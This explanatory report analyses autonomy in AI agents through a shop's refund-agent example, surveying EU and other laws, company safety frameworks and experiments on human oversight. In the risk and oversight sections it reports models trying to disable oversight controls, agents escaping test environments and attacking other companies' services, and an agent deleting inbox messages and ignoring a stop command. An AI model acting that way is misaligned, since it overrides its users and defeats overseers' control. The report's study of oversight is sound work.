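In the two cases where people recovered everything, a copy existed outside the agent's reach. An assessor who finds an action reversible should therefore also check whether the agent could destroy the means of reversing it. At the shop, the agent should not be able to edit the payment log, because the shop would need it to find the wrong refunds.

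These cases do not show how often agents cause harm, because nobody reports the many tasks that go well. Incident counts have the same weakness. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose to more than 600 after February 2023. AI use and press interest in AI also grew greatly over that period, so the count cannot show whether each use became more dangerous.

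### Autonomy and catastrophic risk

The worst outcomes that researchers worry about are far larger than a deleted database. They include an AI system that people can no longer control and that harms a large part of humanity. The argument of Adewumi and colleagues has roughly these steps:

1. The system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want, perhaps because it has changed the goal they gave it.
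2. It can act on that goal without anyone's agreement.
3. It has enough capability and access to do enormous damage.
4. People cannot stop or correct it in time, possibly because it resists.

High autonomy is the second condition. It also makes the fourth more likely, because when no person approves the actions, the problem is less likely to be noticed early. But autonomy alone is not enough. The refund agent in setup D meets the second condition but clearly fails the third.

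Adewumi and colleagues cite experiments that Meinke and colleagues published in 2024 as evidence for the fourth step. In these experiments, leading models tried to disable oversight controls after being strongly prompted to pursue a goal. This shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the experiments provide little evidence of whether a current system would succeed.

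A system can cause a catastrophe without inventing its own goals. Adewumi and colleagues consider an autonomous weapon dangerous enough if it merely adapts to its surroundings without responsible human oversight, because it is so effective that an ordinary error could cause a catastrophe.

People can also lose control gradually, when agents do more than anyone can follow. At the clerk's 30 seconds per check, checking a million actions a month would take more than 8,300 hours, or about 52 people working full time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step as agents carry out longer chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible each action is.

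Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that supervising AI agents can wear down the attention and skill people need to do it well. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired people approve plans without reading them closely, and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. The loop is a hypothesis, but each part is plausible, and an organisation might not notice it because approval rates would look good.

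### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that some systems have too much autonomy to be worth building. Their scale describes how much of a program the model controls:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several preset paths the program follows |
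| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what details |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and products, and considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They found that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but it increases the risks to safety, security and privacy, and an early mistake can spread through later steps. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

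One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only when they compared different warning systems. This is a strong argument for human control over actions that are both catastrophic and irreversible, but a much weaker one for human control over minor actions such as issuing a $40 refund.

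The review is also qualitative. It gives reasons to expect risk to grow with autonomy, but it does not measure how much risk the last step adds or compare that risk with the benefits. Anthropic's finding that some highly autonomous tool calls carry little risk suggests the relationship depends on what the agent is doing.

Much of the dispute is about what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues' scale applies the term to any agent that writes and runs new code, which many programming agents already do. Their written definition is narrower and covers only systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". A programming agent that works in a sealed container and asks before every command would be fully autonomous on the scale but not by the definition. Adewumi and colleagues reserve the term for a system that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Setup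 D, which is highly autonomous on the OECD's scale, would not be fully autonomous under either of the narrower definitions.

One reply is that containment can make full autonomy acceptable. Feng and colleagues suggest that a closed environment could keep an agent's harms away from everyone else, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's exception for contained systems relies on the same idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also recommends sandboxing. This reply is convincing for a program that plays Go, but less so for capable agents with access to computers, since agents have already escaped from supposedly secure test environments. California is now suing OpenAI over one such case, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports the allegation that 700 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

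Others would allow full autonomy only in limited settings, where the tasks are narrow and mistakes do little harm. A refund agent could work without approvals if the payment software capped each refund and sent money only to the original card. Mitchell and colleagues might not object, because people would have set constraints that the agent could not change. The disagreement is about agents that could alter their own constraints. For these agents, limiting the setting helps only if the limits stay in force.

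Feng and colleagues think that developers may be able to demonstrate, in select cases, that human intervention makes results worse, though they do not describe such a case. The International AI Safety Report notes that some decisions happen too quickly for a person to intervene and that human bias and error can add to the risk.

At the refund desk, for example, suppose the clerk catches 80 of the agent's 100 mistakes but also wrongly overturns 1% of its 9,900 correct decisions. That creates 99 new mistakes, so the total rises from 100 to 119. The clerk reduces the total only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. Before adding a human check, an assessor should therefore measure both how many mistakes people catch and how many they introduce.

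This reply supports fewer human checks on individual decisions, but not giving up control of the system. The shop could keep the power to stop the agent, change its instructions or reduce its limits while letting it settle ordinary refunds alone. Even Feng and colleagues' most autonomous agent has an emergency off-switch.

Another objection is economic, that people slow down useful work. Adewumi and colleagues answer that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of value. That may be true, but it does not show that the work would be unsafe without them. A better answer is that how much a delay matters depends on the action. Waiting an hour for approval would annoy a customer who wants a refund, but it would be worthwhile for a hospital or a power station if it prevented an irreversible mistake.

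Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for agents that can both do severe, irreversible harm and remove the limits on their own behaviour. The refund agent is not one of them as long as its limits are in payment software that it cannot edit. If an engineer let it rewrite that software, the argument would begin to apply, even if every refund were still only $40.

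## Laws and safety frameworks that refer to autonomy

If the shop moves its refund agent from setup B, where the clerk approves each payment, to setup D, where the agent usually pays at once, the agent's autonomy rises from low to high. Whether the shop's legal duties also change depends on the rule. Some rules apply only when no person makes the decision. Others apply because of what the system is for or what its model can do, and autonomy at most affects how strict they are.

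### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote in full the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A recital to the Act explains this as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act imposes no duties based on autonomy alone. It also sets no minimum level of autonomy, so both an agent that only drafts decisions and one that makes payments can meet the definition.

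Duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on a system's risk category. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and requires some others, such as chatbots, to be transparent. It sets no requirements for the rest. An estimate cited by the European Commission when the Act was still a proposal put this last group at 85% of AI systems.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list. The credit-scoring system that the OECD rates as low in autonomy is therefore high-risk, while the refund agent is not, even in setup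 D.

According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to a system's classification, because it cannot change what the system is for. A developer therefore cannot avoid the requirements by adding an approval button to a system that decides who gets a loan.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly. As Slaughter and May, another law firm, explains, a system with a listed purpose is exempt if it poses no significant risk because it only does one of the following:

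- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in decisions without replacing a person's assessment
- performs a preparatory task

According to LexBlog, the type of human involvement may help a provider show that one of these descriptions fits, but the draft interprets all four narrowly. At a benefits office, an agent that sorted letters by topic might qualify, but one that drafted a decision on every claim probably would not, even if an official signed each decision. The draft also treats linked agents as a group when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among them.

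Agents with no fixed purpose are harder to classify. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This rule stops providers from avoiding the high-risk classification by leaving a system's purpose open, but it could also make many general-purpose agents high-risk or lead providers to write long lists of exclusions that customers ignore. A customer that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can acquire the provider's duties.

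The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or both.

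The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

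Article 14 does not define levels of autonomy or match them to measures, so a provider could defend a one-hour veto as proportionate, and an authority could reply that nobody is at the desk for most of that hour. Technical standards should eventually give more detail, but they are late. This delay was one of the two reasons the EU gave for postponing the high-risk requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The other was that national authorities were behind schedule in setting up supervision.

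| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions and the original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for purposes listed in Annex III, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for regulated products, including Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |

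As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has to comply with Article 14. Many systems already in use will be exempt at first, because the requirements apply to systems from before the starting date only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent may lose this exemption sooner than older software would if its provider keeps replacing its model or adding tools, though the Omnibus does not list which changes count as significant.

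### Autonomy as a property of a model

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, the kind that usually underlie agents. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact.

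The criteria for such a decision, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, the data and computing power used to train it, its number of users and, in the words of Recital 111, "its level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". Annex XIII places autonomy and tool access under benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, so autonomy here is closer to capability than to the absence of a person. The refund agent's model would therefore be assessed the same way in all four setups.

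The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* is its main general guidance on agents under the Act. According to the guidance, the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover agents, so agents are not a separate legal category. Autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission decides whether to designate a model. The guidance also mentions the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which an agent could break, for example, by pressuring confused customers into dropping valid claims. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

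Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. They can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents, and lists loss of control among the risks they must always assess. Developers therefore have to look at tools and human oversight as well as the model's test scores, which makes the Code more useful for agents than the computing threshold.

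The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But experts disagree about whether these powers cover models still in testing, the stage at which several agents broke into other companies' systems. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, points out that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", so its application to unreleased models is unclear.

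The Commission seems right about the duty to manage risk, since it would make little sense to begin assessing loss of control on the day of release. Gori's doubt is stronger about remedies, because a product that was never on sale cannot be recalled. There are already test cases. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

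### Decisions without a person

The GDPR comes closest to basing its rules on whether a person is involved in a decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

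Article 22 has applied since 2018, and the main dispute is about the word "solely". Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, token human involvement does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

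The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated a score, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A system can therefore fall under Article 22 even if it has no power to act. Such a system rates low for autonomy on the OECD's scale because a bank employee makes the final decision, but under this ruling the employee makes little difference if the score nearly always determines the answer.

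In 2025, the UK Parliament adopted similar wording, defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The European Commission proposed rewording the EU's rule, Article 22, in November 2025, so an assessor should check its current text.

### Setups B and D under the EU rules

In this example, the online shop sells to customers in the EU and built the refund agent itself on another company's model. The agent writes to customers directly.

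| Rule | Setup B: the clerk approves | Setup D: the agent acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's definition of an AI system | Covered | Covered |
| High-risk requirements, including Article 14 | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Duty to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system | Applies | Applies |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Fall on the model's developer | Fall on the model's developer |
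| GDPR Article 22 | Does not apply if the clerk really reviews decisions | May apply to some refusals |

The AI Act treats the two setups the same way. Deciding refund requests is not one of the purposes in Annex III, so Article 14 does not require the shop to employ a clerk. The shop must tell customers that they are writing to an AI system, under a rule that took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The final transparency guidelines mention agents, and according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exception for cases where the AI is obvious is limited. The shop should therefore put the notice in the agent's first message.

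A national authority would normally supervise the shop. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone is responsible when one company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the system based on it. If the shop used a refund agent built by the model's developer, the AI Office would supervise that system.

Only the GDPR might distinguish setup B from setup D. In D, the agent settles 9,000 requests a month without a person's involvement. A wrongly refused $40 refund probably does not affect most customers significantly, although a customer could argue that refusing a refund guaranteed by consumer law has a legal effect. Closing someone's account for suspected fraud would be more serious. The shop could avoid most of the uncertainty by letting any customer ask the clerk for a review. Even if 500 customers did so each month, the reviews would take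 just over four hours in total at 30 seconds each.

Setup B is safer only if the clerk's approval is meaningful. A clerk with 40 hours a month for 10,000 decisions has about 14 seconds for each, less than half the time a proper check takes. A court that followed the reasoning in the Uber case could treat many of those decisions as solely automated. The software would still require approval, so someone reading the design documents would not see the problem.

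Under the AI Act, a small change of purpose would matter more than the move from B to D. If the agent also assessed whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, it would be doing credit assessment, a listed purpose, and the high-risk requirements would apply in both setups from December 2027. The same is true of an agent that decides benefit claims for a public office. Article 14 would require different oversight of that agent in B and D because its level of autonomy differs.

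### Cars and weapons

Two older sets of rules make autonomy the main trigger, and both concern machines with a well-defined task.

Germany's Road Traffic Act distinguishes vehicles roughly as the SAE levels do. Rules from 2017 cover cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over, roughly SAE level 3. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to resume control without delay. Rules from 2021 cover vehicles that need no driver within an approved operating area, roughly level 4. These vehicles must be able to bring themselves to a safe stop and must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes.

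As autonomy rises, the law therefore moves duties from the driver to the vehicle's maker, its owner and the supervisor. The vehicle must reach a safe state by itself when it meets a problem it cannot handle, so the law does not rely on the supervisor watching constantly. The shop could apply this idea in setup C by having the software hold refunds whenever the clerk is away.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. The revised version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that meets the first definition counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it, whereas on the OECD's scale the power to veto would put it in a lower category.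 By analogy, refund setups C and D would both be autonomous under the directive.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department deliberately leaves "appropriate" flexible. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle one by one. The requirements apply to the department's own staff, and the department can change them without Congress.

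Autonomy works fairly well as a trigger in both cases because the law specifies the task. People may disagree about what counts as selecting a target, but they do not first have to decide which of a system's many activities the autonomy level describes.

### Official guidance on agents

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reports that the framework's definition covers systems that use AI agents to plan several steps towards a set goal. The framework states that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but it lists some degree of independent planning and action as common features.

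The voluntary framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make particular people accountable, add technical controls, and prepare users for their own responsibilities. It treats autonomy as one risk factor among others, such as access to sensitive data and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. It also recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. Setup D could be acceptable under this approach if the shop capped its payments.

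Raji and Bashir call it apparently the only formal framework devoted to agentic AI. That was reasonable in early 2026, but it could wrongly suggest that agents are otherwise unregulated. The AI Act and the GDPR already cover agents, and data protection authorities have published advice on them.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports technical standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST had also asked the public how to secure agents, and proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. None of this created a legal duty or an official scale of autonomy, but a standard way of identifying agents would probably help assessors find out whose permission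 an agent was using.

### Company safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. These frameworks were once purely voluntary, but a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must also have one.

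In these frameworks, autonomy means what a model could do with little or no help. In 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had "model autonomy" as one of its main categories. In 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had an autonomy threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, or dramatically speed up AI progress.

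Feng and colleagues criticise the Anthropic and DeepMind frameworks for treating autonomy as "a hazy concept" and defining it through examples of complex tasks that a system might complete alone. In their example, such a definition can miss a money-making agent that needs one click of approval, although it may be as dangerous as one that needs none.

The later versions rely less on autonomy as a separate category. Their main thresholds concern AI research, because a model that speeds up its own development could make other risks arrive sooner. The table summarises the thresholds and adds a judgement on whether each would cover a model that needs an occasional click from a person.

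| Framework | Threshold | Covers a model that needs a click? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Yes, under the second test |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past | Yes |
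| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | Fully automates the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Unclear |
| Anthropic, February 2026, research | Fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top research teams | Yes, under the second test |
| Anthropic, February 2026, sabotage | Staff rely heavily on a model that has broad access and some capacity to act alone | Probably |

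Much of the criticism therefore does not apply to the later thresholds. A threshold based on acceleration depends on the result, whether or not a person approved some of the steps. "Fully automates" is still ambiguous. If a model needed ten approvals of 30 seconds each to finish a week's work, a strict reader could say that it had not fully automated the job, even though people would have spent only five minutes on it. A company could remove the ambiguity by stating how much human time its definition allows, and by testing models with a person who approves everything. All three companies revise their frameworks often, so an assessor should look for newer versions before relying on any of these thresholds.

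Anthropic's sabotage threshold also differs in kind from the others because it includes how much people depend on a model and what the model can access, so applying it is close to assessing a deployment. Two companies could use the same model, and only one of them might give it enough access to do serious damage.

How much a user's approval matters also depends on the threat. A criminal who wants an agent to commit fraud will approve every step, so the requirement protects nobody. If the agent itself is pursuing a harmful goal against its user's wishes, approval can reduce the risk because an honest and attentive user might refuse, but only if they understand what they are approving. Feng and colleagues' criticism is therefore strongest for misuse.

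The companies attach different duties to their thresholds. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with a "High" capability, and during development for a model with a "Critical" one. DeepMind's framework links thresholds to security measures and to a review of the case for release. Even a precise threshold has little effect if the company can decide for itself that the duty no longer applies. The 2026 version of Anthropic's framework relies heavily on published risk reports, and it weakened an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were not ready.

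### Which trigger to use

A rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings a system within its scope. Each of these rules relies mainly on one of three.

| Trigger | Examples | Could removing the clerk bring the refund agent within the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The AI Act's high-risk list | No |
| Model capability | The AI Act's rules on systemic risk, and company frameworks | No |
| Human involvement | GDPR Article 22, Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if the decision is of the kind the rule covers |

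The best argument for regulating by use is that regulators can tell a lot about who a system could hurt from its purpose. Wrongly refusing a benefit can leave a family without food, even if several officials approved the refusal. Purpose is also harder to disguise than human involvement, since a company has to tell customers what its product does. But a list of uses can miss an agent that does serious damage while performing an ordinary task. For example, a coding agent could delete a company's database without having any of the purposes listed in Annex III.

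Regulation by capability can begin before a model has a particular use, so it suits dangers that arise during testing. It also puts the duty on the few companies that can examine the model. However, it does not account for how the model is deployed. It is easy to check whether a model meets the computing threshold, but this does not show whether a shop has connected the model to its bank account.

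A trigger based on human involvement responds to this difference and gives organisations a reason to keep people involved, but the involvement could be only nominal. If a law applied only to agents that acted without approval, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each action, even with only 14 seconds per decision. Regulators would then have to examine working hours and approval times, as courts already do under Article 22. Trained assessors and ordinary users both often disagree about autonomy levels, so companies close to the boundary would not know whether the law covered them.

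These weaknesses matter less when autonomy determines how strict a duty is, as in Article 14. A mistaken rating then leads to somewhat too much or too little oversight, rather than exempting the system. For most agents, it seems better to decide whether a rule applies based on the agent's use and possible harm, and then set the amount of oversight based on its autonomy. Capability rules are still necessary for the underlying models, especially before release.

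Article 14 follows this pattern but covers only high-risk uses, so the refund agent could pay out $60,000 over a weekend without breaching it. A regulator could fill that gap by requiring modest safeguards, such as a spending limit and a working off-switch, for any agent that can move money or delete data. The limit would cost a shop like this one little, and it would apply whether or not anyone could prove that the clerk had been reading.

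## Choosing human oversight

Even where the law requires human oversight, organisations can mostly decide what form it takes. Seven forms are common, and many organisations will need more than one.

| Form | What the overseer needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Time for every action, the facts behind it, the skill to judge it and the authority to refuse | Approvals take a second or two, and refusals almost never happen |
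| Approval of selected actions | The same for fewer actions, and a reliable rule for selecting them | Serious mistakes turn up among actions nobody saw |
| Veto period | Presence during the period, a prompt alert and a way to hold the action | Actions go ahead while nobody is at the desk |
| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Steady attention, a live view, the skill to spot a wrong turn and a pause button | People discover mistakes only when the task is over |
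| Checks on a sample afterwards | Full records, time to read them and the authority to change the agent | The same mistake appears month after month |
| Limits on tools and spending | Technical skill to set them and the authority to refuse exceptions | Engineers raise a limit whenever the agent reaches it |
| Off-switch | An alert, permission to act without asking first and another way to do the work | Work continues after someone uses it, or nobody dares to use it |

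A reviewer's authority to refuse is easy to overlook. A clerk who has to explain every refusal to a manager, but never an approval, has a good reason to approve.

Approving each action gives a person the most control in theory, but it can lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Plans may need changing more often, or people may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

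If people do think harder about large decisions, it makes sense to ask them to approve only selected actions. In a long task, the organisation also has to decide when to ask. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that spaces out checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time spent finding a mistake and redoing later steps. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checks than with a single check at the end. This method would suit the shop's 50-step supplier accounts better than refunds, each of which is a single decision. The model is designed to save time, so an irreversible step still needs its own approval.

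With a veto period, the machine's choice stands unless someone objects, and an organisation can get used to not objecting. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions two Patriot missile accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures of the missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the deaths, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

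Being able to interrupt an agent is of little use to people who don't know when to check its work. In an early study by Zhou and colleagues, six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control from the agent.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards can show whether the agent is getting worse, although it cannot prevent a mistake. If the shop's clerk reviewed 500 random decisions a month, the review would take about four hours and the sample would contain about five mistakes. If the agent's error rate tripled, the sample would contain about 15, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce.

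Limits on an agent's tools and spending are effective even when nobody is watching it, but they need maintenance. Anthropic describes isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

An off-switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without doing so, and did not stop when she told it to. *AgentStripes* (2026), a set of graded criteria for agents, requires an emergency stop to halt ongoing work. At the shop, the switch should cut off the agent's access to the payment interface and cancel any queued payments. Someone should test it regularly, and someone has to be reachable at weekends to use it.

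### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Recent experiments suggest that people miss many of an agent's mistakes, but that they do better with more information, time and skill.

In the largest of these experiments, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

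The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. But low stakes do not easily explain why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, although people who approve commands quickly may also see more prompts.

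Sometimes an approval prompt leaves out what the person needs to know. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw data.

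Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about requests like this. People who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Others also saw the user's original instructions, the history of earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do combined with those steps. They approved 24.2%, but their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%. Most of the improvement came from having the facts, since people who saw them in a plain log approved 32.5% of unsafe requests. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

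The clerk's screen should therefore show the order, any earlier refunds and the relevant policy rule next to each proposal, all taken from the shop's own systems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two of them. The researchers later designed a clearer display, and the 12 people who tested it found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

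Confidence was also misleading in an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect that passed the basic checks. The programmers resolved 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In 79% of the failed tasks, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

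Skill in the task seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A shop would probably do better with a reviewer who knows refunds well than with one who uses many AI tools.

People could in theory avoid repeated decisions by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated agent that took seven actions beyond what its user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. When a model selected which actions to ask about, participants blocked 53.9%,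 even though the model had referred all seven to them.

People who wrote their own rules blocked only 97 of 245 such actions (39.6%). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. A rule such as "never refund the same parcel twice" would protect the shop better than one that requires the clerk's approval each time.

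An earlier and much larger study by Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to see who relies on a machine's advice. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. Most then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The estimate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. People were also more likely to follow advice when told that its source had been extensively tested. Changing an answer was sometimes correct, so these figures measure how often people relied on advice, not how often they missed an error. They still suggest that a brief introduction to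 AI could make some overseers more trusting without making them better at oversight.

All this evidence shares a weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, but only one in 100 of the refund agent's decisions is wrong, so the clerk may find it harder to stay alert for mistakes.

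Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and keeping up their skill in the work they oversee. A shop with one clerk cannot rotate people, but it can spread the checks through the day and have the clerk decide some requests before seeing the agent's answer.

### When approval pays for itself

The clerk's 83 hours of checking in setup B cost $2,500 a month in wages. In setup D, the 1,000 referred requests take about eight hours and cost $250, so letting the agent act alone on the other 9,000 saves $2,250 a month.

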